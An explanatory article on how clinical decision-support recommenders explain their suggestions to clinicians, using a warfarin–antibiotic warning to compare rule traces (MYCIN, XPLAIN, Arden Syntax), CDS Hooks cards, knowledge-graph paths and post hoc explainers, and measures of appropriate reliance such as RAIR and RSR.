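# How clinical decision-support recommenders explain their suggestions to clinicians

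## What clinical recommenders do and what they can show a clinician

Clinical decision support (CDS) software gives clinicians patient-specific information or suggestions when they are making a decision. A recommender is a CDS system that proposes, ranks or warns against options such as diagnoses, drugs or tests. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to rule-based programs of the late 1950s. Present-day recommenders typically use the diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results in the patient's electronic health record, and show their suggestions on screen while the clinician is writing an order.

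The clinician still makes the decision and is responsible for it. Some recommenders therefore show the basis for a suggestion, on the theory that clinicians who can see it will more often accept good advice and reject bad advice.

### A warning about warfarin

A doctor treating a urinary tract infection orders the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The decision-support software warns of a bleeding risk.

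Warfarin leaves little margin for error. It blocks an enzyme that activates vitamin K, so the body makes fewer working clotting factors. Doctors monitor this effect with a blood test, the international normalized ratio (INR). A higher INR means slower clotting, and the usual target is 2 to 3. *Warfarin and Antibiotics* (Vega, Smith and colleagues, 2023) summarizes several studies of what the antibiotic does to patients on warfarin. In a study of people aged 65 or older, the antibiotic was associated with 2.7 times the odds of a hospital admission for bleeding. In a study of veterans, 31% of the patients who received it reached an INR of 5 or more. Doctors can still combine the two drugs with care, and UC San Diego Health's guidance page for clinicians, *Drug Interactions*, advises them to expect to cut the warfarin dose by 25–50%. A doctor who sees the warning can therefore choose another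 antibiotic, lower the warfarin dose and test the INR early, or carry on as planned.

An invented warning with everything on it might look like this:

> Warfarin + trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole: increased risk of bleeding. Sulfamethoxazole inhibits CYP2C9, the liver enzyme that breaks down warfarin, so warfarin builds up. Source: 2023 review of warfarin and antibiotics. Confidence: 0.9. Severity: major.

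The sentence about CYP2C9 gives the inference path, the chain of rules or links that leads from the patient's data to the suggestion. There can be more than one path. *Warfarin + Sulfamethoxazole-trimethoprim*, a decision table by Malone, Horn and other drug-interaction experts, lists two further mechanisms: the antibiotic disturbs gut bacteria that make vitamin K, and it displaces warfarin from the blood proteins that bind it. The gut mechanism is a less certain explanation to show a clinician, because *Venous Thromboembolism and Gut Dysbiosis*, a 2026 review, finds its contribution hard to separate from the conventional mechanisms.

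A cited source shows a doctor where a fact in a warning comes from, and it can also give details the warning had no room for. For example, the review by Vega and colleagues describes a study in which the odds ratio for gastrointestinal bleeding peaked at 2.54 on days 6 to 10 after the antibiotic and fell to 1.18 by days 16 to 20. That timing is directly relevant to when to repeat the INR.

The confidence value indicates how strongly the system holds its conclusion. It need not be a probability, and the invented warning doesn't show whether 0.9 is one. The severity label indicates how bad the harm would be if the clinician ignored the warning. A system can be nearly certain of a mild rash and doubtful about a fatal bleed, so neither confidence nor severity can be inferred from the other. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* lists an interaction's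 severity and probability as separate grounds for choosing which warnings to include.

Expert guidance does not require all of this. *A Minimal Information Model for Potential Drug-Drug Interactions* (Hochheiser, Jing and colleagues, 2021) presents ten items that a World Wide Web Consortium task force drew up for describing a drug interaction. Mechanism, evidence and seriousness are among the required items, but the list does not include a confidence value. The closest item is the frequency of harm among patients who take both drugs, and the task force expected that figure to be missing for most interactions. The task force's full report, *A Minimum Representation of Potential Drug-Drug Interaction Knowledge and Evidence* (Boyce, Garcia and colleagues, 2019), adds that if the mechanism is unknown, the description must say so explicitly.

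### Kinds of recommender

A rule-based system applies if-then statements written by people. HL7's *Potential Drug-Drug Interaction (PDDI) Clinical Decision Support*, a draft guide from a body that sets standards for health data, contains a complete rule for warfarin and the anti-inflammatory painkillers known as NSAIDs. When the clinician selects or signs an order, the rule checks whether the new drug is on a list of NSAIDs and whether the record holds a warfarin prescription from the last 100 days. If both are true, the clinician sees a card that reads "Increased risk of bleeding", graded "warning". For diclofenac applied to the skin, the grade drops to "info". The same rule would cover the present case if trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole replaced the list of NSAIDs. Showing the conditions also helps clinicians see where they might be wrong. A doctor who sees that the warfarin condition depends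 on a prescription date can recall that this patient stopped warfarin a month ago.

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between entities. Sherafatmandjoo, Akbari and Rahmati (2026), in *Semantic Reasoning in Medicine*, describe its basic unit as a triple of entity, relation and entity. Software that follows links can connect sulfamethoxazole to warfarin through two triples, (sulfamethoxazole, inhibits, CYP2C9) and (CYP2C9, breaks down, warfarin), even if nobody wrote a rule about the pair. But a large graph contains many such paths, and a path between two drugs may not matter to any patient. PrimeKG, a medical graph that combines 20 curated sources, has about 4 million links.

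A statistical model learns patterns from past records. Given the patient's age, INR history and drug list, it might estimate an 8% risk of a bleed in the next month. It stores numerical weights, not medical statements as a graph does. A person can read off how the inputs produced the output in a small model, such as a linear formula or a decision tree, but can't do so directly in a large neural network.

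A language model produces text by predicting what is likely to come next, and developers can connect one to a graph so that it also uses retrieved facts. DR.KNOWS, one of the systems that Sherafatmandjoo and colleagues survey, takes a clinical note, retrieves relevant paths from a graph built on a large medical vocabulary, ranks them, and adds the selected ones to the model's input. A clinician can check these paths, but the diagnostic reasoning that the model then writes may not follow them.

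### Records of a computation and explanations composed afterwards

When a rule fires, the software can log which conditions it tested and which facts met them. This log, called a rule trace, records the computation itself. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised on infections, could print one. A neural network leaves no comparable log in medical terms, so developers run a second procedure on the finished model, such as one that estimates how much each input contributed to the output. Gambetti and colleagues call such methods post hoc and contrast them with models whose workings a person can trace directly.

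An explanation generated after a rating can be true and still misleading. Suppose a neural network rates the two drugs as dangerous together because they often appear in the charts of very ill patients. The software then searches a knowledge graph for a path between the drugs and displays the one through CYP2C9. Every link in that path is correct, but the network used none of them in its rating. Checking the path confirms some pharmacology but doesn't help the doctor judge whether the network's next warning will be right.

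A faithful record shows that the software used a rule, but the rule may still be medically unsound. The medical reason why a rule or link is sound is called its justification, and a system has to store and display it separately from the trace.

Most of the research with clinicians concerns composed explanations. Of the 31 evaluations that Gambetti and colleagues reviewed, more than 80% used post hoc methods, and the typical evaluation had fewer than 25 clinicians. These findings may not fully apply to rule traces and graph paths.

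### Trust, accuracy and appropriate reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trust is the belief that a system will help the user reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the user has something to lose. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is what the user then does, which others can observe. A junior doctor may distrust a warning but obey it because hospital policy requires it, and a senior doctor may trust the software but override it for a particular patient. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's answers on a trust scale correlated only moderately with how often they followed the advice (r = .425), which leaves about four fifths of the variation unexplained.

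Accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives this case-by-case definition of appropriate reliance as a common one, and reports that explanations have rarely achieved such reliance.

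An explanation can increase trust while making decisions worse, because it may be convincing whether or not the advice is right. A fluent sentence about CYP2C9, for example, reads just as well under a mistaken warning as under a correct one. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier work found that people given long written explanations tend to believe the plausible ones without examining their accuracy or logic. If an explanation makes clinicians follow all advice more often, their decisions improve when the advice is right and worsen when it is wrong, so the overall effect depends on how often the advice is right.

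*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows that appropriate reliance can rise even when explanations do not measurably help people tell good advice from bad. Adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but their effect on whether participants followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, participants in one comparison overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

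### Two ratios for reliance

Accuracy has a blind spot of its own. If the doctor had already decided against the antibiotic, a correct warning changes nothing, yet the outcome counts as a correct decision and as agreement with the software. Schemmer and colleagues get round this by asking for one judgment before the advice and another after it. They set aside every case in which the first judgment and the advice agree, and compute two ratios from the rest:

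- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases in which the clinician switches to the right answer ÷ all cases with a wrong first judgment and right advice
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases in which the clinician keeps the right answer ÷ all cases with a right first judgment and wrong advice

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and a clinician who scored 1 on both would never follow bad advice or reject good advice when the two disagreed. In an invented example with 200 prescriptions, the clinician's first judgment is right in 140 and the software's advice is right in 160. The example has two versions, one in which the clinician sees only the advice and one in which the advice comes with an explanation.

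| First judgment | Advice | Cases | Right in the end, bare advice | Right in the end, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Wrong | Right | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | 24 | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 200 | 154 | 152 |

With advice alone, RAIR is 20/50 = 0.40 and RSR is 24/30 = 0.80. Adding the explanation raises RAIR to 30/50 = 0.60 and lowers RSR to 12/30 = 0.40. The clinician now sides with the software in 48 of the 80 disagreements, up from 26, and would quite likely report more trust in it, but accuracy falls from 77% to 76%.

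The net gain over the first judgments is RAIR × 50 − (1 − RSR) × 30, which is 14 prescriptions with bare advice and 12 with the explanation. If there had been only 10 cases where the first judgment was right and the advice was wrong, instead of 30, the same ratios would have given gains of 18 and 24, and the explanation would have appeared to help. We can therefore infer little about one piece of software from an accuracy result for another with a different error rate, unless the study also reports the ratios.

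Schemmer and colleagues use the term "appropriate reliance" only when the person with advice does better than both the person alone and the software alone. Neither column meets that standard, because the software alone would have got 160 right.

Their own experiment had 199 people sort genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Highlighting the words that had influenced the software raised RAIR from 30% to 39%, a result of borderline statistical significance, while RSR showed no clear change (72% and 69%). Average trust, measured by questionnaire, was practically the same in both groups, so it did not reflect the change in behaviour. In medicine, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that dermatologists with more trust had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, the same trade-off as in the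 invented table.

Researchers have adopted the ratios, though mostly outside clinics. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. Ten used RAIR and nine used RSR, but 20 of the 22 recruited novices.

RAIR and RSR suit the warfarin warning well because the order is the doctor's first judgment. If the order was unsafe as written, the warning is right, and changing the order counts towards RAIR. If the doctor had already lowered the warfarin dose and booked an INR test, a warning to stop is wrong, and overriding it counts towards RSR. The override rates that hospitals report combine both situations in one number.

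## How rule-based systems show their reasoning

MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford in the 1970s, suggested which bacteria were probably causing an infection and which antibiotics to give. During a consultation, the doctor typed answers to the program's questions about the patient and could ask why the information was needed at any point. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN produced its replies.

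### A rule in code and in English

MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted mostly of if-then rules obtained from experts. Rule 009, for example, identified a bacterium from its shape and its reaction to the Gram stain, a dye test that divides bacteria into two broad groups.

| Code | English |
|---|---|
| `(SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)` | If the organism is gram-negative |
| `(SAME CNTXT MORPH COCCUS)` | and it is a coccus (round), |
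| `(CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800)` | then there is strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that it is *Neisseria* |

CNTXT is a placeholder for the organism under discussion. The 800 in the code, written as .8 in the English version, is a certainty factor, MYCIN's measure of confidence.

MYCIN generates the English version of each rule from the rule's code. The rules use a library of 60 building blocks, such as SAME and CONCLUDE, and each block has a phrase template with blanks that MYCIN fills in when it prints a rule. An expert who adds a rule made of existing blocks doesn't have to write the English by hand, and changing a rule's code also changes its English version.

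### Backward chaining and the history tree

MYCIN starts with a question, such as "What is this organism?", and looks up the rules that could answer it. Rule 009 requires the Gram stain and the shape, so MYCIN treats each as a smaller question, which it answers by applying further rules or prompting the doctor. It then returns to Rule 009. Programmers call this backward chaining because the program works from the conclusion back to the data.

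Along the way MYCIN builds a record called the history tree. Each entry is a goal, with the question the program asked or the rules it tried. For every rule, the record also holds whether it succeeded and, if not, which condition failed. Here is part of a published tree, put into plain words:

```
What is the organism?               Rule 009 failed; Rule 003 succeeded
 ├─ What is its Gram stain?         asked the doctor (question 11)
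 └─ What is its category?           Rule 037 succeeded
     └─ Is the infection
        hospital-acquired?          asked the doctor (question 15)
```

Rule 009 should fail here because the organism is a rod, not a coccus. (The published tree blames the Gram stain condition, but the dialogue printed with it describes a gram-negative organism, so that condition holds.)

### The dialogue about a hospital-acquired infection

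In the published dialogue, MYCIN's question 15 is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. MYCIN prints its interpretation of the request, then moves one level up the tree and prints the goal behind the question, which is to find the organism's category.

Next it prints Rule 037, separating the established conditions from the open ones. The program has established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). The open condition is that the patient did not catch the infection in hospital. If that is true, there is strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*, and weak evidence (.1) that it is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

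A second WHY shows the reasoning one level further up. MYCIN needs the category to identify the organism, which it would do with Rule 003. That rule compares the organism's oxygen requirements with those of the category's members.

The HOW command goes down the reasoning tree, from a conclusion to the rules and data behind it. MYCIN numbers the lines of its answers, so the doctor can type HOW 1.3 to ask how it established that the organism is facultative. MYCIN replies that Rule 027 gave .8 for facultative and .2 for anaerobic. HOW 1.1 asks about the Gram stain, and MYCIN replies "You said so", because the doctor entered it in answer to question 11. A doctor who had typed the wrong Gram stain could use a few of these commands to trace a surprising conclusion back to that entry.

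The tree can also be used to answer questions about things that did not happen. When asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, MYCIN showed the one rule that could have identified the organism as streptococcus and the condition in that rule that was false. When asked how it had used the organism's oxygen requirements, it listed three rules that had used them, five that had failed because of them, and nine that had failed for some other reason. When asked whether it had looked for a blood count, it answered that it had not needed one. Only Rule 109 used the count, to help determine whether the organism was a contaminant, and the consultation had never required that conclusion.

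### Why a trace does not justify a rule

MYCIN's answer to WHY doesn't explain the medical reason an infection caught outside hospital should point to the Enterobacteriaceae. The program could print Rule 037 again, but it could not explain the rule further.

William Clancey ran into this problem while building GUIDON, a program that was meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, points out that MYCIN translated WHY into a narrow question about its own rules: which rule needs this fact, and what does that rule conclude? The example that makes the gap plainest is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. A trace can report that the patient is seven, that the rule applied, and that the program therefore excluded the drug. The medical reason is a chain of causes that appears nowhere in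 the rule:

tetracycline → binds in growing bone → permanently discolours the teeth → an undesirable change → avoid the drug

MYCIN doesn't need this chain, because the intermediate steps are the same for every child, but a doctor may need it when a case is unusual. Suppose a seven-year-old has a life-threatening infection and tetracycline is the best available treatment. A doctor who knows that the harm is stained teeth can weigh it against the danger of the infection, but the rule alone doesn't include that information.

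Clancey sorts MYCIN's rules into four kinds: those that classify something by its properties, those that rest on a definition, those that rest on everyday facts (a male patient is not pregnant), and those that rest on causes. Naming the property, definition or fact is enough to explain the first three kinds, but causal rules need more explanation.

A trace can also mislead readers about the medicine. Some of MYCIN's rules check that the patient is over 17 before they check for alcoholism. The age condition stops the program from asking whether a small child is an alcoholic, but in a printed rule it looks like a medical risk factor. The order of questions can mislead too. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, so it could ask about alcoholism before steroids just because someone had entered the alcoholism rule earlier.

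The developers could not easily have got the missing reasons by asking the experts. Clancey found that physicians very often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct, or gave reasons slowly and tentatively. Explanations also have no natural stopping point. An explanation of the tetracycline rule could continue down to the chemistry of how the drug binds to bone, a level of detail few prescribers want.

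*Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, by Wallis and Shortliffe, describes a prototype designed to match the detail of its explanations to the user. It gave every concept a complexity score, and users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. A user at level 3 who asked how overactive parathyroid glands cause kidney stones was told only that the glands raise blood calcium and that high blood calcium causes stones. If the user asked for more detail, the explanation added the steps involving bone breakdown and calcium in the urine. Where the developers chose not to break a rule into smaller steps, they could attach a short written justification to it.

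### XPLAIN and the digitalis program

William Swartout worked on a program at MIT that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose helpful dose is close to its poisonous one. The program could print an English trace of its code. Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* shows what it printed for a patient with myxedema, a thyroid condition that makes digitalis riskier. The program added myxedema to one list, removed it from another, set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67, and added myxedema to a third list. Only the 0.67 affects the dose, and a reader has to infer from the trace that the program is lowering it.

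In 1979 Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud. Some asked about its methods, which a trace can show. Others were unsure what the program's questions meant. One did not know whether abnormal but steady kidney function counted as "stable". Some wanted medical reasons, such as why the program had recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout had to explain in person that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.

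Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, compares such a program to a recipe. A cook can follow the recipe and bake a good cake without knowing what the baking powder is for. Whoever devised the recipe did know, and Swartout wanted to capture that kind of knowledge while the program was being made. XPLAIN therefore included an automatic programmer that drew on two stores of knowledge to write the digitalis advisor and kept a record of its decisions.

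The domain model held causal facts. One of them is that low potassium makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of rhythm. Another is that too much digitalis does the same. The domain principles held general methods. The principle for anticipating a drug's toxicity had three parts:

- **Goal:** anticipate toxicity.
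- **Rationale:** look for a finding that causes a dangerous change which the drug also causes.
- **Method:** if the patient has that finding, reduce the dose; otherwise keep it.

The automatic programmer searched the domain model for anything that fitted the rationale. Low potassium fitted, so it wrote code to check potassium and reduce the dose, and it stored the match with the code. When the finished advisor asked for the patient's potassium and the doctor typed WHY, XPLAIN turned the stored goal, rationale and method into English. It told the doctor that low potassium and digitalis both make the same dangerous heart rhythm more likely, so the program would lower the dose if potassium was low. High calcium also fitted the rationale. When the advisor asked about calcium next and the doctor typed WHY again, XPLAIN gave a shorter answer that referred back to potassium.

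XPLAIN's justification gives the reason the automatic programmer used to produce the code, so it is faithful to the program in a way that a paragraph added later may not be. It can still be wrong if the causal facts are wrong. Encoding the facts and principles also takes work, and XPLAIN handled only a few of the conditions that increase sensitivity to digitalis. Swartout demonstrates the improvement by comparing the old and new printed answers, but that comparison can't show whether doctors make better decisions with the new ones.

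### The explanation slot in Arden Syntax

Arden Syntax is a standard language for writing medical rules, maintained by HL7, the health-data standards body. HL7 reaffirmed version 2.10 as a full standard in August 2024 and published version 3.0 for trial use in March 2025 (HL7, *Arden Syntax*). Laakso (2026) announced a further trial-use release of 3.0 on 1 July 2026 in *STU Publication of Health Level Seven Arden Syntax for Medical Logic Systems*. The main change in version 3.0 is support for FHIR, HL7's current format for exchanging health records, according to the Australian Digital Health Agency's *HL7 Arden Syntax for Medical Logic Systems Edition 3.0*.

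An Arden rule is a text file called a medical logic module, divided into labelled slots. The slots for version, institution, author, specialist and date record the rule's provenance. Others hold the logic and the documentation. The warfarin warning could look like this, with the provenance slots and a few others left out and the cut-offs invented:

```
library:
  purpose:     Prevent bleeding in patients on warfarin;;
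  explanation: Warns when a doctor orders trimethoprim-
               sulfamethoxazole within 100 days of a warfarin
               prescription. Sulfamethoxazole inhibits CYP2C9,
               which breaks down warfarin.;;
  keywords:    warfarin; bleeding;;
  citations:   Vega et al., Warfarin and Antibiotics, 2023;;
knowledge:
  type:        data_driven;;
  data:
    new_order := event {order for trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole};
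    warfarin  := read last {warfarin prescription};
    inr       := read last ({INR result}
                 where it occurred within the past 7 days);
    age       := read last {age in years};;
  evoke:       new_order;;
  logic:
    if warfarin occurred within the past 100 days then
      if inr > 3 or age >= 65 then grade := "critical";
      else grade := "warning";
      endif;
      conclude true;
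    endif;
    conclude false;;
  action:
    write "Increased risk of bleeding. Grade: " || grade;;
```

The curly brackets mark the places where each hospital inserts its own database queries.

HL7's *Arden Syntax 2.10 draft* (2014) requires the explanation slot but makes citations and links to further information optional, so a module with no source can be valid. The *Arden Syntax overview* from Medexter, which sells Arden software, defines the explanation as a description of how the module works. In the warfarin module, the sentence about the 100 days meets that definition, while the sentence about CYP2C9 is the justification, which an author could leave out.

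The explanation is also ordinary text, which brings back a problem that MYCIN's templates avoided. Swartout calls such prewritten answers canned text and warns that programmers can change the text and the code independently. If a hospital shortened the 100 days to 30 in the logic slot but didn't update the explanation, the module would still run and its documentation would be wrong. Filling in the explanation slot also doesn't show the text to a doctor. The action slot produces the warning, which in this module doesn't mention CYP2C9.

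### The warfarin warning as a CDS Hooks card

CDS Hooks is an HL7 standard for connecting an electronic health record to decision-support software that runs elsewhere. At set moments, such as when a doctor signs an order, the record system sends patient data to the software. The software should reply within about half a second, which is too short for a MYCIN-style consultation. It returns its advice as one or more cards.

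HL7's *CDS Hooks*, version 2.0.1, is the current published specification. HL7's build report of 24 November 2026, *Validation Results for CDSHooks*, shows that version 3.0.0 is in preparation. The draft in the *Logical Model* keeps the same fields for a card's contents. The warfarin card below is invented.

| Field | What the standard asks for | Warfarin card |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Required; one sentence under 140 characters | Warfarin + trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole: increased risk of bleeding |
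| Detail | Optional; longer text | Sulfamethoxazole inhibits CYP2C9, the enzyme that breaks down warfarin. Consider another antibiotic, or lower the warfarin dose and test the INR early. |
| Indicator | Required; info, warning or critical | Warning |
| Source | Required; a short label, with an optional web address | Example Hospital drug-interaction rules |
| Links | Optional; web pages or apps | 2023 review of warfarin and antibiotics |
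| Override reasons | Optional; choices for a clinician who rejects the advice | Patient no longer takes warfarin; INR test already booked |

A card can also have buttons that change the order, for example by adding an INR test.

A card's required fields are enough for a warning but not for an explanation. The mechanism goes in the optional detail field, which the record system may hide behind a "view more" link if the card isn't urgent. The source label can name the organization or data set behind the advice, so a card can meet the standard without citing any research. The indicator grades urgency or importance, which is similar to severity but not the same. The card has no separate field for a confidence value, an evidence grade or an inference path.

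Override reasons let clinicians send information back to the software. A doctor who picks "Patient no longer takes warfarin" corrects a fact the software had wrong. HL7's *Change Log* dates these reasons to version 2.0, which also added a way for the record system to report whether the clinician accepted or overrode each card. HL7 does not prescribe a list of reasons, so hospitals that write their own may find their override data hard to compare with other hospitals' data.

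### What the card leaves out

Suppose the patient is 58, received a warfarin prescription 40 days ago, and has had no INR test in the past week. A full trace of the warfarin rule would contain four conditions:

| Condition | Found in the record | Result | On the card? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New order for the antibiotic | Yes | Met | Yes |
| Warfarin prescription in the past 100 days | 40 days ago | Met | Drug only, without the date |
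| INR above 3 in the past 7 days | No result | Unknown | No |
| Aged 65 or over | 58 | Not met | No |

Because the INR is missing, the software can't establish that it is above 3, so the rule falls through to its "else" line and assigns the grade "warning". A patient of the same age whose INR was 2.4 yesterday would get the same card but needs different care. The doctor has a recent baseline for that patient, but should probably order a test for the first before deciding on a dose. MYCIN kept a record of what it had never looked up and could answer questions about it, whereas the card is a fixed message that the doctor can't question by typing WHY.

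The absence of a warning is even harder to interpret. HL7 tells developers that software should return an empty list of cards when it has no advice, and that it must return an error code when it can't obtain data it needs. Neither reply contains a card, so unless the record system displays the error, a doctor who sees no warning can't tell whether the software checked the patient and found no problem or couldn't check at all. MYCIN, by contrast, could list the rules that might have led to a different conclusion and show why each had failed.

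Copying the whole trace onto every card could easily hide the one step that matters among bookkeeping, as Swartout's myxedema trace shows. The patient's age is unlikely to change what this doctor does, but the missing INR might, and "No INR result in the past 7 days" would fit in the detail field. A link could open an app with the full trace for anyone who wants it. HL7's standard allows the detail text and the link but doesn't require either, so the developer decides whether to tell the doctor that the INR was missing.

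## How knowledge-graph systems show paths and sources

When a doctor orders trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a patient on warfarin, software can explain its warning by joining links in a knowledge graph into a path. The doctor can then inspect each link and its source, if the graph records one.

### The warfarin warning as a path

Each link is a triple, and the full warning takes four of them:

| First entity | Relation | Second entity |
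|---|---|---|
| Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole | contains | sulfamethoxazole |
| Sulfamethoxazole | inhibits | CYP2C9 |
| CYP2C9 | breaks down | warfarin |
| Warfarin | can cause | bleeding |

Each triple starts with the entity that ended the one before, so the four form a path. Nunes, Badreddine and Pesquita (2025), in *Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs*, define a path as a chain of this kind in which no entity appears twice. A screen could show a shortened version:

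antibiotic → inhibits → CYP2C9 → breaks down → warfarin → can cause → bleeding

A doctor reading this infers that warfarin builds up when the enzyme is less active, although none of the triples says so. Software needs a general rule to make that inference, such as "a drug that inhibits an enzyme raises the level of any drug the enzyme breaks down". The rule works only if the relations are specific. Rifampicin, another antibiotic, makes the liver produce more CYP2C9, so the body clears warfarin faster and the danger is a clot. If the graph recorded both antibiotics as "affecting" CYP2C9, the software would find the same path for two opposite risks.

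On its own, a path in a knowledge graph contains nothing about the patient, so the software has to connect the patient's record to the graph with triples such as (this patient, takes, warfarin). In a cancer-care example from Nunes and colleagues, a path runs from a named patient to a mutation, the mutated gene, the gene's activity, and a drug that inhibits that activity. Sherafatmandjoo and colleagues describe a system for diabetic kidney disease that merges the data from each visit with a graph of causes, then searches for causal paths of up to three links.

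### Why many paths link any two entities

Software can easily find paths by listing everything linked to the antibiotic, then everything linked to those entities, and so on up to a set length. The difficulty is that this produces so many paths. Hetionet, a public medical graph, has over 2 million links among some 45,000 entities, so an average entity has about 90 links. Following three links from an average entity gives roughly 90 × 90 × 90, or 700,000, paths. That averages about 15 paths to each entity in the graph, with far more leading to well-connected entities.

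The paths also follow different patterns, or types, such as drug–gene–disease. Himmelstein, Zietz and colleagues counted 2,205 types of path with three links or fewer in Hetionet (*Hetnet connectivity search provides rapid insights into how biomedical entities are related*, 2023).

The shortest path between two drugs may not explain why they interact. If the graph contains the triple (sulfamethoxazole, interacts with, warfarin), the shortest path is that one link, which only repeats the warning. *Large Language Models Meet Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Mechanistically Grounded Therapeutic Prioritization* (2026) describes DrugKLM, a system that looks for new uses for existing drugs. DrugKLM searches for shortest paths but leaves out links that could create shortcuts and hide the mechanism. It then scores how well the entities and relations along each path fit together, and gives a language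 model up to ten paths, along with excerpts from research papers and drug labels.

Another problem is that some entities have links to almost everything. Two drugs may both cause nausea, but so do thousands of others, so a path through nausea reveals little about the pair. Himmelstein and colleagues correct for this in two ways. They give less weight to paths through well-connected entities when they count the paths of each type. They also compare the weighted count with counts from shuffled copies of the graph, in which every entity keeps its number of links but has random partners. The comparison gives a P value, the probability of a count at least this high by chance. Each path then gets a score:

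path score = the path's share of the weighted count × −log₁₀(P)

A path that contributes 40% of the count for its type, where P is 0.001, scores 0.4 × 3 = 1.2.

Nunes and colleagues use a related idea in a system called REx. They point out that one can link the drug sunitinib to kidney cancer by noting that it is a cancer drug, that cancer drugs treat cancer, and that kidney cancer is a cancer. Every step is correct, and the path explains nothing about sunitinib. REx therefore favours paths through entities with few links. In its basic form, the information content of an entity is

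IC = −log(number of links the entity has ÷ number of links in the graph)

In a graph of 2 million links, an entity with 20,000 links scores 2 and an entity with 20 links scores 5, using base-10 logarithms. REx averages these scores along each path and keeps the best path of each type. Even so, Nunes and colleagues found an average of 12 relevant paths per drug–disease pair in Hetionet, more than most prescribers would read.

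Rarity is also an uncertain guide to which paths matter. On Hetionet, rewarding it raised REx's score for finding known treatments from 0.392 to 0.427, on a scale where 1 means the right answer always comes first. On PrimeKG, the score was 0.376 with or without the reward. For drug interactions, preferring rare entities could even be harmful. CYP2C9 breaks down many common drugs and warfarin interacts with many, so this preference would lower the ranking of the path the doctor needs.

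An automatic ranking can place a correct path far down the list. Himmelstein and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers took a curated set of known mechanisms for 123 drug–disease pairs and checked where such a ranking placed them. The ranking generally did well, but in some cases it put hundreds or thousands of other paths above the known mechanism, so a screen showing only the top ten would have left the mechanism out.

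A developer of interaction warnings can avoid much of this by allowing only the path types that pharmacologists recognise, such as a drug inhibiting an enzyme that breaks down another drug. The system then works much like a rule-based one, except that the graph supplies the drug pairs. It will miss any interaction whose mechanism doesn't fit the allowed path types.

### Paths that produce a suggestion and paths found later

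Deleting one link in a path and running the software again can show whether the path produced a suggestion. If the warfarin warning came from the path, removing the link (CYP2C9, breaks down, warfarin) also removes the warning, unless another path supports it. If a neural network had already rated the two drugs as dangerous together, the warning stays and the software searches for a different path to display.

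REx can explain its own predictions or, as Nunes and colleagues propose, a hypothesis produced by another model. To make its own prediction, a trained program starts at a drug and chooses one link at a time until it stops, and the entity where it stops is the prediction. The path accurately records the route but doesn't show why the neural network chose each link. When REx is given another model's hypothesis, it finds a path that fits the hypothesis, but the other model may not have used anything on that path.

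*Beyond Traditional Diagnostics* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes KPI, a system that predicts diseases from patients' own descriptions of their symptoms and writes an explanation after making each prediction. In training, KPI uses a medical graph to build a numerical profile of each disease. For a new patient, it turns the description into numbers and picks the disease with the most similar profile. It then retrieves a piece of the graph that matches the patient's words, and a language model that played no part in choosing the disease writes an explanation from it.

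### TxGNN and its Explainer

*A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (Huang, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) describes TxGNN, which suggests existing drugs for 17,080 diseases, 92% of which have no approved drug. TxGNN is meant for researchers and clinicians looking for new treatments rather than for use during a consultation, but it is one of the few graph systems whose paths medical experts have tested.

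TxGNN first turns every entity in a medical graph into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the entity's neighbourhood. It predicts whether drug *j* suits disease *i* with the formula

p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−Σ hᵢ × w × hⱼ))

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the two embeddings, w is a list of learned weights for the relation "treats", and the sum runs over the positions in the lists. The formula contains no path. For a disease with few links, TxGNN also borrows from similar diseases. The borrowed share of the disease's embedding is up to 90% when the graph has nothing relevant on the disease, and about 20% when it has plenty.

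The Explainer is a second program that the developers train after the predictor is finished, using a method called GraphMask. For each link, a small neural network either keeps the information that flows along it or replaces that information with a fixed stand-in. The developers train this network to replace the information on as many links as possible while keeping the predictions close to the originals. Each link gets an importance score from 0 to 1, and the Explainer joins important links into paths between the drug and the disease.

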